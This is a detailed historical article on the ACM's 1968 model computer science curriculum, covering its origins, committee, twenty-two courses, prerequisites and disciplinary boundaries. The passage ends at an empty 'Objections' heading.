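# ACM Curriculum 68 and the standardization of computer science education

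## What was computing education before 1968, and who set out to standardize it?

Curriculum 68 is a plan for a university degree in computer science. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who study and work with computers, published it in March 1968 in its journal, *Communications of the ACM*, and later reprinted it in two collections, ACM (1981) and ACM (1983). The plan describes twenty-two courses, specifies which ones every student should take, and sets out the accompanying mathematics. No university had to follow it, but a list of courses can matter a great deal to a young field. Few universities in the 1960s employed anyone who could say with authority what a computer scientist ought to know. A department could use the list to work out whom to hire and what to ask the dean for. Software engineering, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence have since had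 model degrees, and the question of what a degree should teach now arises for AI safety, the research and practice aimed at preventing harm from AI systems.

Simon Fraser University, in British Columbia, used the ACM's list within months. By the end of July 1968 its mathematics department, where two faculty members taught computing, had drafted an undergraduate programme by deciding what to do with each of the ACM's courses. The department kept the two introductory courses nearly whole and folded part of compiler construction into the course on programming languages. It put off discrete structures (the mathematics of separate objects such as sets and graphs) in case the university could not afford to expand, and admitted that this was not "a particularly satisfactory position". It estimated that it needed about eight faculty. The following February the Faculty of Science ranked computing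 science first among its proposed new programmes. Funt (1969), writing as dean of science, budgeted for eight new posts over three years and described the plan as based on a core "widely employed in both Canadian and American universities". That probably overstated the core's use less than a year after publication, but it shows how the list let a department with two computing teachers cite the judgement of an international society.

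The ACM was founded in 1947 and had about 100,000 members by 2017, according to Dziallas and Fincher's *The History and Purpose of Computing Curricula (1960s to 2000s)* (2017). In 1968 it issued a model curriculum, a recommendation of what a degree should contain, which universities are free to adopt, adapt or ignore. The core of a curriculum is the part that every student of the subject must take. Accreditation is stricter than a model curriculum because an outside body formally assesses whether a degree programme meets published minimum criteria. Hemmendinger's *The ACM and IEEE-CS Guidelines for Undergraduate CS Education* dates the first accreditations by a board set up for computer science to 1986. In 1968, the ACM therefore had no such means of enforcing its recommendations and had to persuade universities to adopt them.

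The idea of boundary work helps to explain why people cared about the contents. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 for what members of a field say and do to separate it from other fields and claim authority over it. He was writing about scientists, and he noticed that they described science differently depending on the rival they had in mind. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed the practical usefulness of science when he set it against religion, and its theoretical character when he set it against mechanics. Gieryn thought scientists did this to move into territory that others claimed, shut out competitors, or keep outsiders from interfering.

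A list of courses can serve the same purposes, because whoever writes it has to decide which topics belong to the new subject and which belong to neighbouring ones. For *ACM Curriculum Reports* (2015), Dziallas and Fincher interviewed people who had worked on the ACM's curricula over five decades. They called one early use of the reports "curriculum as weapon", in which department chairs cited them when arguing for resources or trying to set up a programme. Most of the testimony they quote for this comes from Peter Denning, who chaired a later report, published in 1989. For 1968 they had written answers from a single committee member, Werner Rheinboldt. They print a milder remark from him, that the committee soon saw that choosing the material to teach was a major problem.

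### Teaching in the early 1960s

Early computer designers lectured at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering in 1946. Purdue University formed a computer science department in 1962, the first in the world according to *Early Education*, a history page in New York University's online archives. Elsewhere, computing was mostly taught in other departments. Mathematicians taught numerical analysis, the study of how to get reliable numerical answers from calculations, and electrical engineers taught switching theory, the logic of circuits. Separate data processing courses covered commercial work. Many universities also ran a computing centre, whose main duty was to serve computer users across campus. The ACM committee worried that teaching tied too closely to such a centre would be reduced to "mere training in techniques having only transient value".

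Statistics had developed piecemeal inside many departments. The committee warned that computing would do the same, with duplicated courses and diluted programmes, unless universities gave it a separate academic unit.

Teachers were scarce because graduate programmes in computer science had only begun to produce them, and industry and government were competing for the same people. The committee advised universities to recruit from mathematics, electrical engineering and industry, and to accept candidates with computing experience and a degree in a related subject. It estimated that the smallest workable faculty was perhaps five full-time posts. It found very few books, even for the introductory course, that gave enough attention to algorithms, and it told deans to lighten teaching loads so that staff could search the literature and write their own materials. Much of the content had not existed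 ten or fifteen years before. The committee wrote that anyone who had graduated in a computing-related field in the early 1960s was already out of date unless they had made a determined effort to keep learning.

A degree programme also needed regular access to at least a medium-sized computer, which cost $20,000 a month or more to operate. The committee estimated that running students' jobs for an elementary course cost about $30 per student for each semester hour of credit. For a three-hour course that comes to $90, close to the $95 a year that a presidential advisory panel had estimated for one student's chemistry laboratory. The committee used the comparison to argue that universities should pay for computing as they paid for any other laboratory science.

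Nearly half of the associate and bachelor's programmes in data processing, computer science and similar subjects offered in 1966–67 lacked quality in either hardware or courses, according to a survey reviewed in *Using computers in higher education* (1971).

The number of degree programmes still grew. The committee published estimates of how many programmes institutions ran in 1964–65 and how many they expected to run by 1968–69. The estimates came from a survey by committee member John Hamblen of the Southern Regional Education Board.

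| Name of programme | Bachelor's, 1964–65 | Bachelor's, 1968–69 (projected) | Master's, 1964–65 | Master's, 1968–69 (projected) | Doctoral, 1964–65 | Doctoral, 1968–69 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 11 | 92 | 17 | 76 | 12 | 38 |
| Data processing | 6 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Information science | 2 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| Similar programmes | 25 | 40 | 29 | 40 | 21 | 28 |

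Scanned copies of the ACM collections blur two of these entries, the 76 and the 6, and the figures here are the likeliest readings.

In 1964–65 more universities offered a master's or a doctorate called computer science than offered a bachelor's degree under that name. The field had started at the graduate level, but the planned growth was in bachelor's programmes in computer science, which were to increase more than eightfold in four years. About a quarter of the bachelor's programmes in the table were called computer science in 1964–65, compared with about three fifths of those projected for 1968–69. The committee acknowledged that some of these plans would not be carried out, but the shift in names did continue. Hamblen (1972), in *Production and Utilization of Computer Manpower in U. S. Higher Education*, drew on three such surveys and found that programmes were settling on two names,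 computer science and data processing.

There was still no agreement on whether undergraduates should be able to major in computer science. *Computer Science Curriculum Developments in the USA in the 1960s* (Gupta, 2004) describes several conferences on whether universities should offer computer science programmes. Opponents of the undergraduate major thought it would produce narrow specialists. They wanted students to major in an established subject such as mathematics and take some computing courses, which they argued would also be better preparation for graduate work in computer science. The committee thought it more useful to write guidelines quickly than to keep debating whether the degree was desirable, because about a third of the American universities that granted doctorates already had undergraduate programmes in computer science or expected to have them by 1970. It also tried to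 meet the objection about narrowness by keeping the plan broad. It warned universities against starting too early, since a rush of students into required courses could lower standards just when the field needed them high.

### How the committee worked

Dziallas and Fincher trace the effort to standardize computing education to informal conversations in the 1950s and 1960s among directors of university computing centres, who had to run machines and find room for courses. In 1962 the ACM's Education Committee formed a subcommittee on computer science. For its first few years, the subcommittee did little more than hold panel discussions at national meetings.

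A panel at the ACM's 1963 national conference led to an April 1964 special issue of *Communications of the ACM* on curricula, edited by Bernard Galler. In the lead article Thomas Keenan, who later served on the committee, defined computer science as the study of how systems, arrays of symbols and mechanical languages are organized when people use them to process and communicate information. According to Hemmendinger, Keenan gave the subject four concerns: the organization of equipment (he counted the people who worked with it as part of the system), the software that controls the equipment, the procedures and theories for specifying a computation, and applications in other disciplines. He also distinguished five audiences, from students who wanted a general education to future researchers. Keenan did not propose a curriculum, but Bruce Arden of Michigan and Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute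 of Technology each described an ambitious first course. Students would study algorithms, the languages for expressing them, abstract and real machines, and the problems that arise because a machine can hold only a finite number of digits. Other articles in the issue dealt with numerical analysis and logic, and William Atchison and Hamblen surveyed existing university curricula.

The subcommittee became an independent committee of the ACM in 1964. In September 1965 it published *An undergraduate program in computer science*, generally known as the Preliminary Recommendations, which says that the committee made a definite effort to reach concrete suggestions only after it became independent. The report also defined computer science as dealing with information "in the same sense that physics is concerned with energy", and specifically with representing, storing, manipulating and presenting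 information in automatic systems. This definition is more abstract than Keenan's, and by comparing the subject with physics the committee made a claim about its standing as well as its content.

The Preliminary Recommendations contained sixteen courses, of which only five were compulsory:

- an introduction to algorithmic processes
- computer organization
- information structures
- algorithmic languages and compilers
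- numerical calculus

The committee strongly recommended four more, covering logic design, two terms of numerical analysis, and computer and programming systems. The remaining seven were advanced electives, including automata theory, formal languages and heuristic programming (an early form of artificial intelligence). Students also had to take five mathematics courses, covering calculus, analysis and linear algebra. The committee meant this small core to serve future graduate students in computer science and other fields, as well as future writers of systems software or applications. It was already moving the subject away from the mathematicians' version of it. As Hemmendinger points out, numerical computation was prominent among the courses as a whole but took up only one of the compulsory five, and most of the others focused on algorithms.

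In July 1965, two months before the Preliminary Recommendations appeared, the National Science Foundation awarded the committee a grant that became the main support for a thorough revision. The members collected comments, met for writing sessions that IBM and others hosted, and revised the list of courses. Eleven of the original sixteen survived, at least in spirit. The committee split two others in half, dropped three because they belonged more properly to neighbouring disciplines, and added seven new ones, bringing the total in Curriculum 68 to twenty-two. While people still argued over whether the subject was a science, the committee chose the name "computer science", which Allen Newell, Perlis and Herbert Simon had defended in a letter to *Science* in 1967.

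The final report lists twelve committee members. Atchison, of the University of Maryland, was chairman. Earl Schweppe, the secretary, and Rheinboldt were also from Maryland, the only university with more than one member. The others were Samuel Conte of Purdue, Thomas Hull of Toronto, Keenan of Rochester, William Kehl of the University of California at Los Angeles, Edward McCluskey of Stanford, Silvio Navarro of Kentucky, William Viavant of Utah, David Young of Texas, and Hamblen, who also worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Navarro died in a plane crash in April 1967, and the committee dedicated the report to him.

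Maryland's part was larger than its three seats suggest. Rheinboldt was the first director of its computing centre and hired Schweppe in 1963, along with Richard Austing, who later helped write the ACM's next curriculum in 1978. Atchison arrived in 1966 as the centre's second director. For several years, the people most responsible for the national model of a computer science degree worked at a university that had no computer science department until 1973. Dziallas and Fincher describe a circle based on personal acquaintance. Austing recalled that he had "kind of got mixed up" in the work through the other three, and that Atchison brought him into the ACM.

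The ACM committee also drew on outsiders, thanking thirty-six people who had served as consultants or given considerable help, among them George Forsythe of Stanford, Donald Knuth (then at the California Institute of Technology) and Richard Hamming of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Another twenty-eight sent written comments, drafted parts of course outlines or helped in other ways. Thirty-one of the thirty-six worked at universities, and none of the committee's twelve members listed a company as an affiliation. The consultation was wide for its time, but most of the people consulted were academics who already taught computing, which may partly explain why the curriculum gave so little room to commercial data processing.

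### The other committees

Three bodies besides the ACM had published guidelines that the committee considered prominent enough to name. Two of them represented disciplines in which much of the teaching already took place.

Mathematicians made recommendations for computing education before the ACM did. In May 1964 the Committee on the Undergraduate Program in Mathematics (CUPM), part of the Mathematical Association of America, recommended the mathematics that undergraduates should study if they meant to work in computing. The committee thus treated computing as something a mathematics programme prepares people for. When Simon Fraser's mathematicians compared these recommendations with the ACM's curriculum, they found that the ACM's two courses in numerical analysis matched two on the CUPM list. The ACM's committee took the calculus, algebra and probability courses for its degree from another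 CUPM report, a general college curriculum of 1965, because mathematics courses varied so much between universities that it needed a common reference.

The electrical engineers wanted a computing degree inside their own departments. The Commission on Engineering Education's committee on computer sciences in electrical engineering, known as COSINE, reported in September 1967. A condensed version, *Computer science in electrical engineering*, came out in March 1968, the same month as Curriculum 68. The engineers conceded that it would be unreasonable to equate computer science with electrical engineering or treat it as a branch of the field, but they argued that their departments had the staff, the equipment and long experience with information-processing technology, and so had a special responsibility to train large numbers of computer engineers and scientists. They wanted students who took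 their programme to be as competent as graduates of computer science departments, though not necessarily in the same topics. They also wanted every electrical engineering student to learn as much about digital systems as about continuous ones, and to use the computer as a tool in all engineering courses.

The COSINE Committee's list was looser than the ACM's. It named four basic areas (programming principles, computation structures, discrete mathematics, and a theoretical area called machines, languages and algorithms) and twelve elective ones. The committee insisted that an area need not correspond to a single course, since no one curriculum could suit every department. Numerical methods, which the ACM made compulsory, were among the electives. Although the committee's members were engineers, they preferred students to learn the features of programming languages before machine organization,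 so that the standard design would look "less sacred" and students would think about alternatives. The committee declined to say which department should own which course. Despite the rivalry between disciplines, the two groups overlapped. McCluskey sat on both committees, and David Evans of Utah, a COSINE member, was one of the ACM's consultants.

The third body, the education committee of the British Computer Society, published its guidance as an annual education review, which filled some seventy pages of the society's *Computer Bulletin* in June 1967. The ACM's committee listed the review with the American reports as an aid to institutions setting up programmes, and said it had benefited from exchanging ideas with all three groups.

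In February 1969, with many curriculum lists in circulation, Perlis invited about forty people to a conference on computer science education under the National Academy of Sciences. His letter is in the same archive file as Olsen (1969), a computer manufacturer's note about teaching children to program. He wanted an audit of existing programmes, a comparison with the ACM and COSINE outlines, and a discussion of accreditation and standardization. He also asked whether professional societies were "the appropriate groups to recommend or set curricula" and what orderly alternatives there might be. He listed McCluskey, who had helped write both outlines, as chair of the audit group.

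## What did Curriculum 68 require students to learn?

Curriculum 68 required at least ten courses in computer science and six in mathematics. The ACM's committee classified the whole subject before describing any courses, and the required courses covered only part of that classification. Most of the required coursework covered the principles of programs and machines. The committee left most uses of computers to electives and graduate study.

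### The three divisions of computer science

The committee divided computer science into seventeen areas under three headings. One heading, "Information structures and processes", covers data structures, programming languages and models of computation. A data structure, such as a list or a table, is a way of arranging data so that a program can find and change it. A model of computation is a simplified mathematical machine that theorists use to work out what computers can do. Much of this material applies to computers of any design.

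"Information processing systems" covers four areas of hardware and software: computer design, translators, operating systems and special-purpose systems. Translators include compilers, which turn human-readable programs into instructions for a particular machine. Special-purpose systems include analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages.

The committee used "methodologies" to mean broad areas of application that share structures and techniques. It listed ten: numerical mathematics, data processing, symbol manipulation, text processing, computer graphics, simulation, information retrieval, artificial intelligence, process control (running machine tools or experiments by computer) and computer-aided instruction.

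The committee admitted that any such system was "somewhat arbitrary", and its own separated some neighbouring topics. For example, it put the analysis of switching circuits under models of computation and arithmetic circuits under computer design. The committee deliberately weighted the required courses towards structures and systems. Methodologies contained ten of the seventeen areas, but only one compulsory course, numerical calculus, belonged mainly to it.

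### The twenty-two courses

The committee wrote a catalogue entry, a list of prerequisites, a detailed outline and a reading list for each course. It intended the four basic courses for the first two years of a degree. Third- and fourth-year undergraduates or graduate students could take the nine intermediate and nine advanced courses. A course counted as advanced if it required more preparation or dealt with a special application.

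Most courses carried three semester hours of credit. One semester hour meant one hour of lectures or two hours of laboratory work each week for a semester.

| Course | Firm prerequisites | Place in the bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|
| B1 Introduction to Computing | None | Compulsory |
| B2 Computers and Programming | B1 | Compulsory |
| B3 Introduction to Discrete Structures | B1 | Compulsory |
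| B4 Numerical Calculus | B1, mathematical analysis I, linear algebra | Compulsory |
| I1 Data Structures | B2, B3 | Compulsory |
| I2 Programming Languages | B2, B3 | Compulsory |
| I3 Computer Organization | B2, B3 | Compulsory |
| I4 Systems Programming | I1, I2, I3 | Compulsory |
| I5 Compiler Construction | I1, I2 | At least two of I5–I9 |
| I6 Switching Theory | None | At least two of I5–I9 |
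| I7 Sequential Machines | B3 or algebraic structures | At least two of I5–I9 |
| I8 Numerical Analysis I | B1, mathematical analysis II | At least two of I5–I9 |
| I9 Numerical Analysis II | B1, mathematical analysis II | At least two of I5–I9 |
| A1 Formal Languages and Syntactic Analysis | I1, I2 | Elective |
| A2 Advanced Computer Organization | I3 | Elective |
| A3 Analog and Hybrid Computing | B1, mathematical analysis II | Elective |
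| A4 System Simulation | I4, probability and statistics | Elective |
| A5 Information Organization and Retrieval | I1 | Elective |
| A6 Computer Graphics | I1 | Elective |
| A7 Theory of Computability | B3 or algebraic structures | Elective |
| A8 Large-scale Information Processing Systems | A4, operations research or optimization theory | Elective |
| A9 Artificial Intelligence and Heuristic Programming | I1 | Elective |

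The committee also named prerequisites that it considered desirable but not essential, which the table leaves out. Switching theory has only desirable ones.

### Programming, machines and numerical work

Introduction to Computing (B1) assumed three years of high school mathematics. Students worked mostly in one programming language, to learn it well enough to tackle substantial problems, and perhaps used a very different one for a problem or two. Teachers were to stress the difference between an algorithm, which is a method for solving a problem, and a program, which expresses the method in a particular language. Students wrote several small programs early on and at least one large one. The committee suggested giving 15% of the time to analysing problems, the largest share, and 5% to finding errors and testing programs. It credited Perlis's first course at Carnegie as a strong influence.

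In Computers and Programming (B2), students learned what happens inside a computer when a program runs. They wrote programs in machine language, the numerical codes that a computer executes directly, and in assembly language, which replaces those codes with short names. They used one computer extensively, but the committee did not want the course to become "mere training in how to program one machine" and asked teachers to compare that computer with other designs. The outline also covers the logical equivalence of hardware and software, meaning that a designer can provide the same operation as either a circuit or a program.

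Numerical Calculus (B4) taught the approximate methods that computers use for scientific problems. Students wrote programs to estimate the area under a curve and to solve equations, including differential equations. They also studied how errors arise and grow. For instance, a machine that keeps three digits stores one third as 0.333, and multiplying that by three gives 0.999 instead of 1. Over thousands of steps, such errors can ruin a result. The committee wanted students to practise the programming they had just learned, so it thought many of the elementary numerical analysis courses in mathematics departments could not replace B4.

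### Discrete structures

The committee called two of its seven new courses, discrete structures and computer organization, "particularly notable." Hemmendinger traces part of the discrete structures course (B3) to constructive logic, an elective in the 1965 recommendations. The committee added graph theory, but he thinks its more important changes were moving the material down to the elementary level and making it compulsory. Later committees removed the subject from the computer science core and then restored it.

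A computer stores separate symbols and works in separate steps, so reasoning about programs calls for discrete mathematics rather than calculus, which describes quantities that change smoothly. Curriculum 68's outline for its discrete structures course has four parts, each with separate lists of theory and applications, which the committee expected teachers to mix.

The part on sets covers ways to relate the members of one set to those of another, put things in order, and count arrangements. Among its examples, the committee listed the set of all subsets of an *n*-element set beside the set of all *n*-digit binary numbers, which match one to one. A subset of the elements *a*, *b* and *c* can be written with a 1 for each element it contains and a 0 for each it lacks, so the subset containing *a* and *c* becomes 101. Each of the eight subsets gets its own number from 000 to 111, and in general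 there are 2ⁿ of each. A programmer can therefore store a subset as a row of binary digits and list all the subsets by counting in binary. Students also learned to define a language as a set of strings of symbols, which they needed later for the theory of programming languages.

Another part covers algebraic structures, which are sets with operations that obey stated rules. One example is the set of all words that can be written in a fixed alphabet, with the operation of joining them end to end. Joining *ab* to *c* and then adding *d* gives the same result as joining *ab* to *cd*. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a semigroup. This set of words is not a group, because adding letters can never undo an earlier joining. The elective on sequential machines, which are abstract machines that change state as they read symbols, uses semigroups.

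The part on logic introduced Boolean algebra, in which variables are either true or false and the operations include "and", "or" and "not". Students drew up truth tables, which give the value of an expression for every combination of inputs, and applied the algebra to switching circuits.

The last part is graph theory. A graph in this sense is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A flow chart is a graph whose lines have a direction, and checking whether a program can ever reach a certain step means checking whether a path leads to that point. An arithmetic expression such as (*a* + *b*) × *c* forms a tree, with multiplication at the top and addition on a branch below it. Students studied algorithms for finding shortest paths and for matching the members of two groups.

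The committee asked for mathematical precision throughout the discrete structures course, with homework that included both theory and programming. It acknowledged that the outline held more than a one-semester course at this level could normally cover, and told teachers to choose the topics that their own later courses would need. It suggested how to divide the time among topics for B1, B2 and I3, but not for discrete structures. Two universities could therefore both have taught the course faithfully and covered rather different mathematics.

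### Computer organization

The 1965 recommendations already required a course called computer organization. Hemmendinger explains that Curriculum 68 separated the subject from assembly-language programming, which went into B2. He thinks this let teachers treat both hardware and software as ways to carry out algorithms, although the committee did not put it that way.

Computer Organization (I3) starts with circuits and Boolean algebra and builds up to whole systems. Students who had taken discrete structures and B2 could follow the steps. For example, adding two binary digits, *A* and *B*, produces a sum digit and a carry. The carry is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the Boolean operation "and". The sum digit is 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is "*A* or *B*, and not both". A half-adder is a circuit that computes these two results. A full adder also accepts a carry from the previous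 column, so a designer can chain full adders to add numbers of any length.

The designer can then choose between a serial adder, which uses one full adder for each column of digits in turn, and a parallel adder, which has a separate full adder for every column and is faster but requires more parts. The committee wanted the course to emphasize such decisions. Students were to compare machines that handle data by the character with machines that handle it by the word (a fixed-length group of digits). They were also to compare machines in which a central clock times every operation with machines that start each operation when the last one finishes.

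The largest share of course time, 15%, went to the organization of complete systems, including the relationship between a computer's design and its software. Basic circuits and Boolean algebra took only 5% each, while memory, arithmetic, control, and input and output took 10% each. Another 10% went to formal languages for describing a computer and to simulation, in which one computer imitates another not yet built. Each student was to design a computer in detail and, if possible, test the design by simulation. The committee also thought it desirable to have a laboratory where students could connect simple logic elements, and it let universities add one for a fourth hour of credit.

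### Data, languages and operating systems

The committee said that people often failed to recognize data structures as a fundamental area. In its course on them (I1), students learned to judge a structure by the operations it makes easy. If a program stores a list in consecutive places in memory, it can go straight to the hundredth item, but to insert a new item it has to move everything that comes after. In a linked list, each item records where to find the next one, so inserting an item means changing only a link or two, but reaching the hundredth item means following all the links before it. The outline has twelve topics, among them trees, sorting, searching and the recovery of memory that a program no longer needs, which is again more than would fit into a semester.

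Programming Languages (I2) was meant to prepare students to learn and evaluate new languages. The outline allots 45 lectures: ten on simple statements, twenty on the structure of languages like ALGOL, seven on languages for handling lists and text, and eight on other topics. In the lectures on simple statements, students learned to rewrite an expression such as *a* + *b* × *c* as *a* *b* *c* × +. A machine can evaluate this form from left to right without brackets or precedence rules, by stacking the values as it reads them and applying each operation to the top two. The committee left the writing of compilers to a separate course, I5.

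Systems Programming (I4) combined these topics in the study of operating systems. It began with batch processing, in which a computer runs one job after another, and used the limitations of that method to introduce systems that run several programs at once for many users. The committee wrote the outline with Multics in mind, a time-sharing system then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but teachers could substitute any reasonably comprehensive system. Students learned how such a system schedules programs, moves data between fast and slow memory, and lets users share some files while keeping others private. One suggested exercise was to design a scheme for restricting access to files. The committee warned that teachers would have to select topics carefully or spread the course over two semesters.

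### The degree rule and a sample timetable

For a bachelor's degree in computer science, the committee set these minimum requirements:

- **Computer science, at least 30 semester hours:** the eight compulsory courses, and at least two chosen from compiler construction, switching theory, sequential machines, numerical analysis I and numerical analysis II.
- **Mathematics, at least 18 semester hours:** introductory calculus, mathematical analysis I, probability and linear algebra, and at least two chosen from mathematical analysis II, advanced multivariate calculus, algebraic structures, and probability and statistics.

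The committee considered programming skill "an important by-product" of the degree, not its main purpose. It still wanted students to become reasonably competent at programming, and thought each should take part in a realistic project, perhaps through a summer job or part-time work in a computing centre.

The ACM printed three sample timetables for the minimum set of courses. The first is for a student who is ready to start calculus on arrival:

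| Semester | Mathematics | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| First year, first | Introductory calculus | B1 Introduction to Computing |
| First year, second | Mathematical analysis I | B2 Computers and Programming |
| Second year, first | Linear algebra | B3 Discrete Structures |
| Second year, second | Mathematical analysis II | B4 Numerical Calculus |
| Third year, first | Probability | I1 Data Structures |
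| Third year, second | Advanced multivariate calculus | I2 Programming Languages |
| Fourth year, first | None | I3 Computer Organization, I8 Numerical Analysis I |
| Fourth year, second | None | I4 Systems Programming, I9 Numerical Analysis II |

This timetable meets the rule exactly. The right-hand column has the eight compulsory courses and the two numerical analysis courses chosen by the student. At three hours each, these ten courses total 30 hours. The mathematics column has the four named courses plus mathematical analysis II and advanced multivariate calculus, for a total of 18 hours. Courses also come after their prerequisites. For example, numerical calculus comes one semester after linear algebra.

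The sixteen required courses total 48 semester hours. The committee assumed that a typical four-year degree had 124, so these courses took up about 39% of it, and the computer science courses alone about 24%. It kept the minimum low so that students could get a liberal education and universities could add requirements. It also suggested limiting computer science electives, perhaps to three, because it expected students to be tempted to overspecialize. Three such electives would raise the total to 57 hours, or about 46% of the degree.

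Ten of the sixteen courses in this timetable are mathematical: the six mathematics courses, discrete structures, numerical calculus and two courses in numerical analysis. A student who took compiler construction and switching theory instead of the two numerical analysis courses would have eight, or nine if switching theory counts as mathematical.

### What the prerequisites made possible

Students take the compulsory courses in sequence, starting with B1 and then both B2 and B3. These two lead to data structures, programming languages and computer organization, all of which are required for systems programming. The sequence takes at least four semesters, although the sample timetable spreads it over eight.

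The committee defended these fairly strict prerequisites by arguing that they let each course cover much more. A teacher of data structures could assume that students had learned in B2 how a computer finds an item in memory and in B3 what a tree is. A teacher of systems programming could start on the design of a file system without first explaining lists, languages or hardware. Without these prerequisites, teachers would have had to spend weeks of each course on introductory material.

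Calculus plays very little part in the prerequisites for the core. Of the eight compulsory computing courses, only numerical calculus requires any of the separate mathematics courses, and none of the other seven depends on numerical calculus. B3, Introduction to Discrete Structures, provides the mathematics for the rest of the core. The committee required the separate mathematics courses because it thought that computer science drew heavily on mathematical ideas and methods. Those courses were directly useful to students who chose numerical analysis, simulation or analog computing.

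The long chain of prerequisites also made some courses hard to schedule. System Simulation (A4) required systems programming, which all three sample timetables placed in the last semester. The committee suggested simulation as an elective for three of its four specializations (computer design, scientific applications and data processing), but a student who followed any of the sample timetables would have graduated before being allowed to take it. The same student could not have taken Large-scale Information Processing Systems (A8), the course closest to commercial data processing, because it required simulation. The third timetable, designed for students who needed a year of basic mathematics first, also broke a stated prerequisite by placing numerical calculus one semester before linear algebra.

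Dziallas and Fincher argue that the early curriculum committees imagined a teacher who would teach the course sequence as written. The chain of prerequisites fits that description, since removing one course affects several others. But the Curriculum 68 committee expected every university to modify the plan. It hoped they would expand it or change its emphasis rather than reduce its quantity or quality, and it acknowledged that weaker prerequisites might also work.

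### Graduate degrees

The committee had warned universities not to start bachelor's degrees too early, but it worried less about graduate programmes. Universities could control graduate admissions more closely, so the shortages of teachers, equipment and textbooks would harm those programmes less.

For a master's degree it recommended at least nine courses. Students would normally take two from each of the three divisions, in different areas, which gave methodologies a much larger place than in the bachelor's degree. The remaining courses were to bring the student to the forefront of one area. The committee described six possible concentrations:

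- theoretical computer science
- applied software
- applied hardware
- numerical mathematics
- instrumentation
- information systems

It left the question of a thesis to each university but strongly recommended practical project work.

Applicants to the master's program did not need a bachelor's degree in computer science. The committee asked for the basic courses, a good deal of mathematics and four intermediate courses in some relevant field, which could be biology, linguistics or library science. It thought graduates in mathematics, physical science or electrical engineering could easily qualify if they had taken some computing. A university could count data structures, programming languages, computer organization and systems programming towards the master's degree if it taught them at a high enough level. The distinction between undergraduate and graduate computer science was still unclear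 in 1968. The committee declined to separate academic master's degrees from professional ones until the field had clearer standards for both.

Curriculum 68 made no recommendations for the doctorate, because doctoral programmes reflected the research interests of each university's faculty and varied too much for detailed advice. But many universities were planning new programmes, and the committee agreed that they needed some idea of what a good one looked like. In 1966 the ACM had asked Thomas Hull, a committee member, to examine the question. He decided to commission a series of articles, each by an expert in one research area. Each expert was to define the area, outline graduate courses, suggest examination questions and thesis topics, and judge how much of the area every doctoral student should have to study.

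### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence was one of the ten areas of methodologies and had one advanced elective, A9. Students could complete the degree without A9, and the committee did not suggest it as an elective for any of its four undergraduate specializations. At master's level, artificial intelligence appears only in the theoretical computer science concentration, though it was among the research areas that Hull's series was to cover.

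The course required data structures, and the committee thought simulation, statistics and some psychology would help. It began with the difference between an algorithm and a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often leads to a solution but does not guarantee one. A chess program cannot examine every possible game, so it needs rules for choosing which moves to examine.

The committee called the artificial intelligence course "essentially descriptive" and suggested teaching it as a survey of what researchers had achieved so far. The outline covered programs that played games, proved theorems, recognized patterns, answered questions and composed music. Learning in neural networks got three lectures, as did music. Students could write a survey article or a program of their own, such as one that played three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The last two lectures covered philosophical questions, including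 the nature of intelligence and what the "thinking machines" of the day still lacked.

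## Where did Curriculum 68 draw the line around computer science?

The ACM's Curriculum 68 described a degree that was not designed for most people who worked with computers. It left operators and most programmers to other courses of study, while claiming some material that mathematicians and electrical engineers already taught. These decisions are boundary work in Gieryn's sense, although the committee rarely argued openly with neighbouring disciplines. Most of the evidence of this boundary work is in small rules about which courses could replace others and which topics belonged to "related areas".

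Curriculum 68 listed twenty-one related areas after the seventeen areas of computer science. Twelve were mathematical, such as linear algebra and number theory, and nine came from physics and engineering. The committee also counted philosophy, linguistics and management as related subjects but gave them no headings, explaining that a full list was not feasible. It left out subjects that merely used computers, such as chemistry and economics, because they would have filled much of a university's catalogue.

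### The borders with mathematics and electrical engineering

The committee adopted CUPM's course descriptions for the required mathematics, leaving mathematicians to decide what goes into calculus and linear algebra. It kept more control over the mathematics that programmers used directly, making discrete structures a computer science course (B3) and warning that many ordinary numerical analysis courses could not replace its numerical calculus course (B4).

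A mathematics department's course in algebraic structures could stand in for B3 only as preparation for two optional theoretical courses, never for the core.

Curriculum 68 divided numerical analysis between computer science and mathematics. It placed "numerical mathematics", which covers numerical algorithms and the errors they produce, inside computer science, and listed "theoretical numerical analysis" as a related area of mathematics. But its definition of numerical mathematics included the theoretical properties of algorithms, so either department could have claimed much of the same material.

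The committee had also ceded three courses to other disciplines since 1965. It did not name them, but they are very probably combinatorics and graph theory, constructive logic, and optimization techniques. These are the only courses on the 1965 list, as Hemmendinger reproduces it, that have no counterpart in 1968, and combinatorial mathematics, mathematical logic and optimization theory all appear among the related areas. B3 still included elements of the first two courses.

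Curriculum 68 drew the line with electrical engineering roughly between the organization of a computer and its electronics. The committee kept computer design, including memory and arithmetic circuits, and left basic electronics, circuit analysis and pulse circuits to the engineers. It was willing to share switching theory, since engineering departments often taught a compatible course, and it thought a computer science department might borrow a course on sequential machines from engineering or develop one jointly. It suggested no such arrangement for computer organization (I3), although the engineers of the COSINE Committee also wanted to teach that subject. The reason may be that I3 was compulsory. The other two courses were optional, so a department could let engineers teach them without giving up any of its core.

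The committee applied the same thinking to staff. It wanted teachers who considered themselves computer scientists, whatever they had studied, and wanted a substantial portion of them to be fully committed to the new subject.

### Work left to others

The committee acknowledged that its degree would not meet all the demand for computing staff. It thought vocational institutes, junior colleges and applied technology programmes could best train operators, coders and many programmers. It expected most applications programmers to come from the fields they worked in. For example, an engineer who wrote programs would have studied engineering and perhaps taken a few computer science courses.

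This rule covered both science and business, but Curriculum 68 gave science a larger place. Scientific computing had one compulsory course, numerical calculus, and two more that counted towards the ten required computing courses, while data processing had no compulsory course. Before taking the elective closest to commercial work, Large-scale Information Processing Systems (A8), a student had to complete eight other computing courses, a course in probability and statistics, and one in optimization or operations research (the use of mathematics to plan an organization's work).

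Curriculum 68 also left the social effects of computing mostly to other departments. The committee called the sociological, economic and educational implications of computing important, but did not consider them the main responsibility of computer science. It hoped that departments such as philosophy and sociology would help develop courses on them and that computer science students would take these courses, but it did not require them. It also thought courses on the economic and political effects of computing would be useful for the quarter of undergraduates who studied subjects such as music and literature and did not necessarily need computers.

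### Objections

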